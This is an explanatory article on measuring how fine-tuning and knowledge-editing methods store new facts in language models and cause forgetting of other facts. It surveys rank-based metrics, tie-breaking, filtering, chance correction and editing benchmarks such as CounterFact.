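# Measuring how fine-tuning updates factual knowledge in a language model: storage of new facts, time cost and forgetting of unrelated facts

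## What a factual update is and what has to be measured

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, given the words so far. Many of its uses depend on facts it absorbed in training, such as who governs a country or which city a landmark stands in. Some of those facts were wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining the whole model to correct them is usually too expensive, so researchers make smaller updates, most often by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. The update should change only the targeted facts. Checking this takes care because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't contain a readable list of facts to compare before and after.

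### Triples and probabilities

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). The subject and relation form a question, the object is its answer, and replacing the object is an exactly defined change. The format leaves out a lot. For example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to exclude every question with several equally valid answers when they built a collection of 432,562 verified triples for *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. Triples also have a direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that linking the Space Needle to Seattle and linking Seattle to the Space Needle take two separate edits.

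To test for a triple, an experimenter turns the triple into a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and reads the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of one). If the answer has several tokens, the experimenter multiplies their probabilities. For example, if the first token of a name has a probability of 0.6 and the second has a probability of 0.9 given the first, the whole name has a probability of 0.54.

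The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can be used to test its knowledge of a fact in several ways. A test may require the right answer to be the most probable of all, to be more probable than one particular alternative, or to reach a certain rank in a list of candidates. The experimenter can also ignore the probabilities and check what the model writes. These tests can disagree, so "the model knows the fact" always means that the model passed one of them.

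### What an update changes

Fine-tuning starts from pairs of a prompt x and a wanted answer y, and adjusts the weights Φ to make the answers more probable. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, it maximises

Σ log P_Φ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where the sum runs over all the pairs and over each token y_t of each answer, given the tokens before it. Other facts appear nowhere in this formula. Yet the same weights serve all of them, so a step that makes "Lyon" more probable as the capital of France may also shift the answer to a question about Seattle.

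Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₀, LoRA makes it multiply by W₀ + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million entries. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, and together they have 98,304 entries. B starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged, and after training the experimenter can permanently add BA to W₀. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices and cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

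Freezing the original weights doesn't keep old facts safe, because every input now passes through the sum of those weights and the LoRA update. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, each method gained 168 right answers, but full fine-tuning lost 188 that the model used to get right, and LoRA lost 176. On medical questions, LoRA lost slightly more than full fine-tuning did.

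Knowledge editors are methods built to change chosen facts without affecting others. Researchers call this lack of side effects locality. These methods fall into three families.

One family of editing methods trains a second network to predict the weight change. The network in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) takes the question, the old answer, the new answer and the gradient (the direction in which fine-tuning would push the weights). MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), learns to turn that gradient into a more targeted change in a single step.

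Another family of methods locates the weights that matter most for recalling a fact and computes the change to them with a formula. ROME, by Meng and colleagues, treats one matrix in the model's middle layers as a lookup table from subjects to their properties. It solves for a change to the matrix that makes looking up the subject return the new property while disturbing other entries as little as possible.

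The remaining family adds memory parameters. CALINET, one of the editors tested in *Editing Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), attaches a few trainable memory slots whose output corrects that of an existing layer. SERAC, described in *ManiEdit* (2026), keeps a bank of edits outside the model and sends a question there when a classifier matches it to a stored edit.

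Each family has a requirement that ordinary fine-tuning avoids. According to Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, a predictor network needs extra labelled data, a computed edit needs matrices prepared in advance, and added memory requires a change to the architecture. They also argue that fine-tuning has a poor reputation in this field because researchers ran it in an unusual way, training on one fact until the model learned it and then moving to the next, so that later facts overwrote earlier ones. Switching to ordinary passes through the whole set of facts raised one fine-tuning method's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.3% to 99.7%. A row labelled "fine-tuning" in a results table can therefore refer to either procedure.

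### Editing a fact and adding one

Cheng and colleagues treat editing and adding as separate tasks. Editing replaces an object that the model now gives, as in changing the capital of France from Paris to Lyon. Adding teaches a fact that the model never had. The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, teach a model about an invented metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled. The model has no old fact about Zorvathine to replace, but the new one conflicts with what it has learned about metals in general.

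The training procedure can be the same in both cases, but the starting point differs. In an edit, one old answer already holds most of the probability, and training has to make the new answer more probable than the old one. It may do so for the wordings in the training data but not for others. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) still found the outdated answer on 9.81% of reworded prompts after a single LoRA update of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The prompts came from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of false facts for testing edits.

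*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on a single set of false triples and split the results by whether the model could already give the true answer before training. Where it could not, it gave the false answer after training for 55.6% of facts. Where it could, it gave only the false answer for 29.1%, and both the true and the false answer, depending on the prompt, for another 37.2%. Replacing a true answer completely was therefore less common than adding a new one, but an experimenter who counted any appearance of the false answer would get 66.3% for the replacements and conclude that edits are easier than additions.

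Edits may also harm unrelated facts more than additions do. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) first taught 2,000 facts to GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model. Accuracy on those facts was about 93% after the model was taught 1,000 new ones, but accuracy on unrelated old facts fell below 60% after it was taught facts that contradicted what it had learned. With full fine-tuning, the contradictions needed twice as many epochs (passes through the data), which could explain some of the harm, but the same pattern appeared with LoRA at fixed training settings.

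Additions can still cause forgetting. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it did not know and 8,000 it did, and accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, full fine-tuning preserved less unrelated knowledge after additions than after edits, though on different datasets. There is good evidence that an old answer interferes with a new one. Which kind of update does more harm to unrelated facts seems to depend on the model, the number of facts and the length of training, and a single score that mixes the two kinds will hide the difference.

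### Testing before and after

In nearly all experiments in this field, the experimenter tests the original model, divides the facts into target facts (to be stored) and a retain set (to be left unchanged), runs the update, and asks the same questions again.

In this example, the target fact is about France and Lyon, as in Zhang and colleagues' illustration, and a fact about the Space Needle should stay unchanged. The probabilities are invented.

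| Question | Before the update | After the update | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France (target: Lyon) | Paris 0.90, Lyon 0.01 | Lyon 0.85, Paris 0.10 | learned |
| City of the Space Needle (retain: Seattle) | Seattle 0.80, Portland 0.05 | Seattle 0.45, Portland 0.40 | kept |

Seattle has lost almost half its probability but still counts as kept, because only the top answer matters in this test. A second update of the same size could make another answer more probable than Seattle.

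Testing the model before training sets a floor for its score. In the main evaluation by O'Neill and colleagues, the original model answered 4% of the questions correctly under lenient grading, so a score of 4% after training would mean it had learned nothing. They also measured a ceiling by putting the fact in the prompt, which gave a score of 91%.

Testing the model before the update also shows which facts it already knows and could therefore forget. Zhang and colleagues sample facts linked to the target, discard any that the model got wrong before the update, and report the flip rate, which is the share of the remaining facts that the model gets wrong afterwards. If 24 facts remain and the model gets 6 of them wrong after the update, the flip rate is 0.25. They word each question identically in both tests, because rewording a question can change the answer even if the model has forgotten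 nothing.

A retain set limited to facts the original model answered correctly can miss an edit's effects on other facts. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. With two of the editors they tried, including MEND, the model then also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. The unedited model had already wrongly called Millikan an astronomer, so such a retain set would exclude him and miss the spillover. De Cao and colleagues' retain accuracy would catch it, because it compares the updated model's predictions with the original model's, right or wrong.

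Fine-tuning also teaches the model the format of the task, which can confound the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues therefore include some known facts in the training data, where accuracy on them shows whether the model has learned the question-and-answer format, and hold out others as the retain set. They also ran a control with no new facts. Its final accuracy on the retain set was 95.8%, against 78.0% for the run with new facts, so the drop comes from the new facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

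Made-up targets like Lyon are useful because the model cannot have learned them as true beforehand. Targets can also come from real changes in the world. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, uses triples whose object changed from one month to the next as targets, and tests them against facts that did not change.

### Four quantities and two extreme cases

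This design yields four quantities. Acquisition is how much more of the target knowledge the model shows after the update than before. Generalization is success on rewordings of a target fact that were not in the training data. Forgetting is the loss of correct answers the model gave before the update. Resource use is the time, computation and data the update took.

An update can do well on one measure and poorly on another. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned only the first layer of a fact-checking model, every edit succeeded and 99.44% of other predictions stayed the same, but the edits carried over to only 42.24% of rewordings. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports how long two editing methods took to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. MEND took 98 seconds, not counting the time to train its second network, and ROME took about 12.3 hours.

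A model that nobody updates forgets nothing and takes no training time, so it gets a perfect result on two of the four quantities. In Cheng and colleagues' tables, the untouched model scores 0 for target facts and 1.000 for retained ones. Real training can end up close to this. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the parts of the model that pass information between words, the model learned 1.0% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the retain set. That is a fine outcome if the goal was only to teach the format, but the retention score doesn't show that the training failed to store the facts.

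At the other extreme, a model trained until it answers "Lyon" to everything would score perfectly on both acquisition and generalization of the France edit. Testing more rewordings of the question would never expose the problem, because the model would answer "Lyon" to those too. Only the retain set would reveal it. If 2 of the set's 1,000 facts happen to have Lyon as their object, the model would keep 0.2% of them.

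Some published results come close to this. In Meng and colleagues' tests, a version of MEND adapted to CounterFact made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100.0% of edits and 97.0% of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable only 5.5% of the time. On the same tests, untouched GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on the edits and 78.1% on the neighbours, rather than 0% and 100%, because the test compares just two answers and the false one is sometimes more probable before any edit. Averaging the edit and neighbour scores gives about 50 for the untouched model and about 53 for the edited one, so the average doesn't reveal the damage to neighbouring facts.

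## Ranking candidate entities to test whether a fact is stored

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model to give Lyon as the capital of France, and the model still answers "Paris". Lyon may have risen from 900th place among the possible answers to second, or only to 850th. Recording Lyon's rank distinguishes these cases, which both count as failures if the experimenter checks only the top answer. This method comes from research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of triples such as (France, capital, Paris). No knowledge graph is complete, so researchers build models that predict missing triples, a task known as link prediction, and judge each model by how high it ranks the right entity.

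### From a query to a rank

*On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter hides the object of a test fact, such as Kampala in (Uganda, capital, Kampala), and has the model score every candidate entity as a possible replacement. Kampala's rank is its position when the candidates are sorted from highest score to lowest.

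Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) illustrate the ranking with four candidates in *BEAR*, a test of factual knowledge for language models. The scores are log-probabilities, so a score closer to zero means a more probable statement. "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2 and ranks first, ahead of the same sentence with Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) and Buenos Aires (−9.8).

In link prediction, researchers usually test each fact twice, once with the object hidden and once with the subject hidden, and average the correct entity's two ranks. This average can mislead for language models, because a model may store a fact in only one direction. For example, ranks of 1 in one direction and 99 in the other average to 50.

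A candidate's rank depends only on how its probability compares with those of the other candidates in the list. Kampala has rank 1 whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.002, as long as every other candidate's is lower. Ranking can therefore detect a weakly stored fact, but a rank of 1 doesn't mean that the model would write the answer when it isn't restricted to the list.

The wording of the query also affects the rank. Wiland and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, on capitals, and its accuracy fell by roughly 80% when they replaced the template "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". Llama 2 models showed no such drop. To account for this sensitivity, they write three templates for each relation and report the average score and its spread.

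### Scoring names of one token and of several

Scoring is easiest when every candidate is a single token. BERT is a masked language model, which means it was trained to fill in blanks in sentences. Given "The capital of France is" and a blank, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a single run scores all the candidates. Petroni and colleagues used this method in LAMA, the 2019 test that started much of this research.

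Most names have more than one token, and each model splits them differently. When Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 UN member states, one version of BERT split 32% of them and RoBERTa, a related model, split 88%. To compare several models by ranking single-token names, an experimenter can use only the names that none of the models split.

Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by adding every entity in the knowledge graph to the vocabulary as a token of its own. The score of entity y for a query x is then

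p(y | x) = p(blank = y | x; W),

where W stands for the model's weights. From the resulting ranks they compute Succ@k for target facts and RK@k for retained ones. The added tokens mean nothing to the model until it has trained on the graph, so the method tests a specialised graph model and can't be applied directly to an ordinary chatbot.

For ordinary language models, the experimenter scores each name piece by piece. If a name a has tokens a₁ to a_T and q is the query, its score is

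S(a) = Σ log p(a_t | q, a_<t),

which is the logarithm of the product of the token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use this sum to decide whether an update has worked. They score the new object against a set of comparison objects and count the fact as stored if the new object comes first. For facts that should stay unchanged they apply a stricter test, in which the model writes its answer freely and the answer must match the expected one. Their success rate for updates and their flip rate for other facts therefore rest on tests of different difficulty.

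Wiland and colleagues score the complete sentence instead of the name alone. If the model reads from left to right and the template ends in the object, both methods rank the candidates in the same order, because the words before the object contribute the same amount for every candidate. Scoring the complete sentence also works when the object comes early. Masked models don't predict text in order, so the experimenter hides each token in turn and adds up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities given the rest of the sentence. When the hidden token is part of a longer word, the experimenter also hides the word's later tokens, because they would make the hidden token easy to guess and long words would score too well.

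A candidate's score can be either the sum or the sum divided by the number of tokens. Wiland and colleagues explain the difference with "gift" and "souvenir". BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". To use invented numbers, suppose "gift" has a probability of 0.1, while the three pieces of "souvenir" have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98.

| Candidate | Probability of the whole word | Summed log-probability | Average per token |
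|---|---|---|---|
| gift | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| souvenir | 0.0098 | −4.63 | −1.54 |

The model assigns "gift" about ten times the probability of "souvenir", but ranking by the average puts "souvenir" first. The last piece of "souvenir" is almost certain after "so" and "uven", and predictable pieces like this raise the average. Averaging therefore favours long names with predictable endings.

Summing log-probabilities has the opposite bias. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so a long official name tends to rank below a short one even if the model links both entities to the subject equally well. Wiland and colleagues found that averaging tended to give lower accuracy on their own benchmark, and they recommend the sum. *MLMLM* (2020), a link-prediction method built on a masked model, instead ranks entities by mean likelihood. If the names of the new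 objects in an experiment are systematically longer or shorter than those of the old ones, either choice can bias the comparison, so it is worth reporting both.

### Summarising many ranks in one number

With n test facts whose ranks are r₁ to r_n, the three common summaries are:

- Hits@k = (number of facts with r_i ≤ k) / n
- Mean rank = (1/n) Σ r_i
- Mean reciprocal rank = (1/n) Σ 1/r_i

Higher is better for Hits@k and mean reciprocal rank, and lower is better for mean rank. Some papers call Hits@k "precision at k".

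If four facts have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 50, Hits@1 is 0.25 because one has rank 1, and Hits@3 is 0.5 because two are in the top three. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.4425, and the mean rank is 57 / 4 = 14.25. The table shows how these values change when one rank changes.

| Ranks | Hits@1 | Hits@3 | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.4425 | 14.25 |
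| 1, **1**, 4, 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5675 | 14.00 |
| 1, 2, **3**, 50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4633 | 14.00 |
| 1, 2, 4, **25** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.4475 | 8.00 |
| 1, 2, 4, **500** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.4380 | 126.75 |

Moving a fact from second place to first doubles Hits@1 but barely changes the mean rank. Hits@1 and Hits@3 do not change when the worst fact moves from 50th to 25th place, although the mean rank falls by nearly half. Any change in rank affects the mean reciprocal rank, but changes in the top few places affect it most.

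These differences can decide which model looks better. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, tested several link-prediction models on FB15k-237, a standard knowledge graph of about 14,500 entities. KBAT had a slightly better mean rank than an older model, ConvE (270 against 285). But ConvE had a Hits@10 of 0.501 against 0.331 for KBAT, and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.324 against 0.157. ConvE ranked far more correct answers near the top, but presumably ranked the ones it missed further down than KBAT did.

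Researchers disagree about the mean reciprocal rank. Berrendorf and colleagues advise against relying on it, citing earlier criticism, while Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, note that the criticism is disputed. A drop from first place to second lowers a fact's reciprocal rank by 0.5, as much as a drop from second place to the bottom of an infinitely long list. This weighting is reasonable if only the top answer will be used, but strange if the aim is to detect partial learning.

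Hoyt and colleagues also show that the mean reciprocal rank is the inverse of the harmonic mean of the ranks, an average that small values dominate. In the example, the harmonic mean is 2.26 and the ordinary mean is 14.25. They propose the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n ranks, as a compromise, and in the example it is 4.47.

Hits@1 comes closest to measuring what most people want to know about a factual update, which is whether the right answer now ranks above the other candidates. It doesn't show improvements in rank below first place, so Berrendorf and colleagues recommend reporting both a Hits@k score and a mean rank.

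### Other true answers and tied scores

Some questions have several right answers. For the query "Germany shares a border with", LAMA lists "Poland" as the answer and counts "Denmark" as an error. If a model ranks Denmark, France and Austria above Poland, Poland has rank 4 even though the three countries above it are also correct.

The standard remedy in link prediction is filtering. Before ranking Poland, the experimenter deletes every other object that the knowledge graph lists as true for the same subject and relation, which moves Poland up to rank 1. Filtering also shortens the candidate list by a different amount for each query. In a toy graph by Berrendorf and colleagues with four entities, one query has three true answers. Ranking one of them means removing the other two, which leaves two candidates, so the worst possible rank is 2.

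Filtering removes only recorded true answers, so Wiland and colleagues chose relations with a single right answer for their benchmark. They also dropped relations, such as the materials an object is made from, that often have incomplete lists in Wikidata, the public database behind the benchmark.

When an update replaces a fact, the old object has to stay in the candidate list, because the test is whether the model now ranks the new object above it. Suppose the update changes the capital of France from Paris to Lyon. A knowledge graph compiled before the update lists Paris as a correct answer, so filtering with that graph removes Paris from the candidates. Lyon may then reach rank 1 even though the model still gives Paris a much higher probability.

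Ties are a less obvious problem. Suppose one candidate scores above the right answer and three others have exactly the same score as it does. The right answer could then occupy any place from 2 to 5. By reading the code behind published systems, Berrendorf and colleagues found several conventions in use:

- The optimistic rank places the right answer first among its equals, which gives 2.
- The pessimistic rank places it last, which gives 5.
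- The realistic rank is the mean of those two, which gives 3.5.
- Many programs simply sort the list and take whatever position results, which depends on the sorting algorithm and the original order of the candidates.

Exact ties are rare in most models, but Sun and colleagues found link-prediction models with thousands of them. For one query on FB15k-237, a model called ConvKB gave 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates the same score as the right one. If no candidate scored higher, the optimistic rank would be 1 and the pessimistic rank 8,521. The ties occurred because a common neural network operation, which replaces negative values with zero, zeroed so many of the model's internal values that different triples became indistinguishable.

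The choice of tie rule had a large effect on published results. CapsE, a related model, had a reported mean reciprocal rank of 0.523 on this graph, far above ConvE's 0.325. When Sun and colleagues ran CapsE themselves, it scored 0.511 with the right answer placed first among entities with equal scores, 0.150 with it placed at random among them, and 0.134 with it placed last. ConvE's score was the same under all three rules, so CapsE's apparent lead came from the tie rule. *MLMLM* also describes the extreme case, in which a model that gives every entity the same score would get a perfect score under the optimistic rule, which places the right answer first.

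Sun and colleagues recommend random placement, and found that the result hardly varied over five runs. Berrendorf and colleagues prefer the realistic rank because it gives the same number every time. Either rule exposes a model that gives every candidate the same score. Exact ties are probably uncommon among a language model's summed log-probabilities, though coarse rounding could create some, and a paper can state its tie-breaking rule in one sentence.

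### Which candidates to include

Mean ranks from candidate lists of different lengths are not comparable, even when they come from the same model. A mean rank of 10 is excellent among a million candidates, but among 20 it is about what guessing would give, since a random order gives an average rank of 10.5.

Berrendorf and colleagues showed this in entity alignment, the task of matching entries for the same entity in two knowledge graphs. The candidates there usually come from the test set, so a smaller test set means a shorter candidate list. They trained a model once and evaluated it on test sets of different sizes. Mean rank and Hits@1 both improved as the test set shrank. Shorter lists also explain part of the rise in scores that some earlier papers observed when they moved examples step by step from the test set to the training set. Those papers had concluded that their models benefited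 from more training data.

When a knowledge graph is large, experimenters may rank the right answer against only a sample of the entities. Hoyt and colleagues mention one benchmark with about 80 million entities that ranks each right answer in a list of only 1,001. This can greatly inflate a model's score. Suppose the right answer ranks 1,000th in the full list, and the experimenter draws 1,000 wrong candidates at random. Only 999 of the 80 million entities score higher, so the sample would contain about 0.012 of them on average, and the right answer would come first nearly 99% of the time.

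The type of candidate matters as much as the number. Most entities in a general knowledge graph can't be the answer to a question about a capital, because they are films, people or chemical compounds. A model can rank all of these low without having stored anything about the country. Candidates of the right type, such as other capitals, make the test harder and more informative.

Even then, a model may rank the right answer first for the wrong reason. In LAMA's data on which continent a place belongs to, the answer is Antarctica in 72% of cases, because the data contain many small Antarctic islands. A model that always puts Antarctica first would have a Hits@1 of 0.72. The question can also contain the answer, as in "Who makes the Apple Watch?" Wiland and colleagues made every answer within a relation equally frequent and removed subjects whose names reveal the object. On the resulting test,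 with at most 60 candidates per list, the smallest GPT-2 ranked the right answer first for 13.5% of facts, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters for 66.9%.

Restricting the candidates to plausible answers has its own drawback, because the model's actual output isn't restricted to them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, tracked 422 facts from the CounterFact collection in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, the model answered 54 of them wrongly, but for 47 of those, the right answer already ranked first among the possible answers of the relation. The model had instead produced a continuation that wasn't an answer, as when a model follows "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the".

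The same model therefore gets 368 of 422 facts right (87%) if the right answer has to rank above every other possible continuation, and 415 (98%) if it has to rank above only the other possible answers.

The two tests also lead to different conclusions about the effect of further fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues trained the model on unrelated new facts, and within 25 to 30 steps its recall of the old ones rose from 87% to about 93%, although none of the old facts appeared in the training data. Every fact that became correct was one of the 47. In the training documents an answer always came directly after the relation, so the model learned to produce an answer at that point rather than some other word. A test that ranks the full vocabulary would suggest that the model had gained knowledge, but it had gained none, as a test that ranks only the possible answers would show, because the right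 answer's rank among them didn't change.

A narrow candidate list can also hide damage. In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, Palit and colleagues split the possible answers to each question into two halves, one containing the answers to the old facts being tested and the other containing the answers to all the new facts. At the worst point of fine-tuning, the model recalled only 12% of those old facts, yet for 86% of them the right answer still ranked first within its own half, which excluded all the answers that training had just made more probable. The 86% figure is useful for finding out whether the old associations survive somewhere in the model, but it greatly overstates how often users would get a correct reply. For an update, the list should at least contain the old object and the objects of the other new facts.

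### Correcting for chance

When lists differ in length, the experimenter can subtract the score that a random order would give. With N candidates, the right answer lands in the top k by luck with probability k/N. Hoyt and colleagues define the adjusted score as

adjusted Hits@k = (Hits@k − k/N) / (1 − k/N),

which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. For the mean rank, Berrendorf and colleagues proposed an index with the same two anchor points. A random order has an expected mean rank of (N + 1)/2, and the index is

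1 − (mean rank − 1) / ((N − 1)/2).

The ranks 1, 2, 4 and 50 are a mediocre result among 50 candidates but an excellent one among 14,505, the number of entities Hoyt and colleagues count in FB15k-237. Hits@10 is 0.75 and the mean rank is 14.25 in both cases. With the larger number of candidates, the adjusted Hits@10 rises from 0.69 to 0.75 and the mean-rank index rises from 0.46 to 0.998.

With N candidates, the mean reciprocal rank expected by chance is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / N, or about 0.18 for 20 candidates. Hoyt and colleagues approximate this as ln N / (N − 1), which gives 0.16 for 20 candidates and becomes more accurate as N grows.

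The correction for chance can reverse a comparison. Hoyt and colleagues evaluated a link-prediction model called TuckER on a graph of 14 nations and on WN18RR, a graph of word meanings with 40,559 entries. The raw mean reciprocal rank was higher on the nations graph, but after the correction the model did better on WN18RR, where ranking near the top by chance is much harder. In other cases the correction only narrows the gap. The mean rank of another model, TransH, was nearly ten times higher on WN18RR (2,126) than on FB15k-237 (219). Berrendorf and colleagues report chance-adjusted indices of 89.6% and 97.0% respectively, so WN18RR is harder for this model for reasons beyond its size.

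The same adjustment is useful for language models. In the benchmark by Wiland and colleagues, the smallest GPT-2 scored 9.4% on relations where each object belongs to a single subject, such as capitals, and 14.0% on the others. The first group has longer lists of candidates, so guessing scores 1.7% there, compared with 5.1% in the second. Adjusted for guessing, the scores are 7.8% and 9.4%, so about two thirds of the gap came from the length of the lists.

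Chance correction assumes that a model without the fact orders the candidates at random, which few models do. Suppose a graph has 14,505 entities, 200 of which are cities, and a model can distinguish cities from other entities but has no information about where anything is. When tested on the city of the Space Needle, it ranks the 200 cities first, in random order. The correct city has an average rank of 100.5, which gives an adjusted index of 0.986, while Hits@1 would be 0.005. A nearly perfect index can therefore reflect only information about the answer's type. Restricting the candidates to the right type reduces this problem, and so does ranking the same candidates with the model as it was before the update. The original model already contains the type information, so a change in the target fact's rank is better evidence that the update stored something.

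### Comparing only the new object with the old one

The shortest possible candidate list has two entries, and a great deal of research on knowledge editing uses it. CounterFact, the collection by Meng and colleagues, contains 21,919 records, each with a true object and a false one that the edit should put in its place. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which

P(new object) > P(old object).

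*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) gives the example of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to rewordings such as "The location of the Eiffel Tower is". The neighbourhood score requires "Paris" to be more probable than "Rome" for the Louvre, which should still be in Paris. The paper makes this test harder by putting the edited statement before the prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in".

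The comparison takes little compute, needs no list of entities and directly measures whether the model now assigns the new fact a higher probability than the old one. Meng and colleagues chose false objects because earlier benchmarks often tested changes where the new answer already had a high probability, and such changes are easy to make.

This test ignores every answer except the old and new ones. Suppose we want to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and the original model gives Paris a probability of 0.90 and Rome 0.02. One edit might raise Rome to 0.85 and lower Paris to 0.10. Another might leave Rome at 0.02, lower Paris to 0.01 and raise London to 0.70. Both edits pass because Rome is now more probable than Paris, but the second has destroyed the old fact without storing the new one, and the model's top answer is London. Ranking all cities would reveal this failure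 because Rome would not be first.

Meng and colleagues also report the average difference between the two probabilities, which distinguishes the first outcome (0.75) from the second (0.01). They combine the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores with a harmonic mean, so that one very low score pulls down the total. The version of MEND that passed nearly every test except those on neighbours gets about 15 out of 100, while an ordinary average would give it 67.5. The harmonic mean therefore reveals damage to neighbours, but it can't detect the London case because all three scores compare the same two objects.

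The test is still used, but its definition varies. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) uses the two-object comparison for efficacy on CounterFact and a different calculation for efficacy on another benchmark, FINE-KED, so the two efficacy scores don't measure the same thing. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) defines the old object as whatever the model predicted before the edit, whereas Meng and colleagues use the true object from the collection. An unedited model would score 0 under the 2026 definition, since nothing can be more probable than its top prediction, but unedited GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% under the original definition. An efficacy of 90% is therefore a gain of 90 points under the 2026 definition and about 68 under the original.

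## A benchmark that ranks both edited and retained facts

CounterFact's usual test compares the new object only with the old one. Cheng and colleagues rank the right answer against every entity in a knowledge graph, and they do the same for facts that the update should not change. They released their benchmark in 2023 and published the final version at the AI conference AAAI in 2024. The benchmark covers edits and additions on two graphs, so it shows in detail what rank-based scores can and can't measure about an update.

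All the experiments use BERT, which is tiny by current standards. In the main experiments, BERT fills in a blank in a triple, and every entity is a single token.

### Choosing the facts

The benchmark draws on two graphs, FB15k-237 (general facts) and WN18RR (word meanings). A language model can often guess a fact from its earlier training, which would make an update look successful even if it had no effect. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose target facts for which the model ranked the right answer below 2,500th place. FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities, so a random order would put about 83% of right answers below that place. The filter excludes facts the model can easily infer, but the model doesn't necessarily rank the remaining facts worse than chance would.

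For edits, the model also has to hold a wrong fact that the update can replace. Cheng and colleagues replaced the right entity in the training data with the one that the original model ranked first, then trained a model on the corrupted data. The caption of their diagram instead describes the corruption as random, but a random entity is usually a less plausible error than a model's own top guess. The edit then has to restore the right entity, whereas a CounterFact edit replaces a true fact with a false one.

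For additions, they trained the model on uncorrupted data and then taught it 2,000 facts that were absent from that data.

The retain set contains facts that the trained model already ranks in the top k, with k = 3 in the published results. ZJUNLP's *DeltaKG*, the code library for the benchmark, stores these facts in a separate file for each dataset, so other researchers can test the same ones.

| Dataset | Task | Triples in initial training | Target facts | Retain set |
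|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-FB15k237 | edit | 310,117 | 3,087 for training, 3,087 for testing | 7,051 |
| E-WN18RR | edit | 93,003 | 1,491 for training, 830 for testing | 5,003 |
| A-FB15k237 | add | 215,082 | 2,000 | 16,872 |
| A-WN18RR | add | 69,721 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

This selection explains why the untouched model scores exactly 0 on the target facts and 1 on the retain set.

The threshold of 2,500 also affects which methods can do well. In *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that lowers the scores of the entities ranked above the right answer instead of raising the right answer's score. It brought the right answer into the top ten for more than half of the facts that started between ranks 11 and 20, but for almost none that started beyond rank 100. Such a method would probably score close to zero on Cheng and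 colleagues' targets. Yet many real corrections need only a small rise in rank, because the right answer, such as the new holder of an office, is often already a plausible candidate.

### How the four scores work

Two of the scores count facts near the top of the ranking:

- Succ@k = (target facts with rank ≤ k after the update) / (all target facts)
- RK@k = (retain-set facts with rank ≤ k after the update) / (retain-set facts with rank ≤ k before it)

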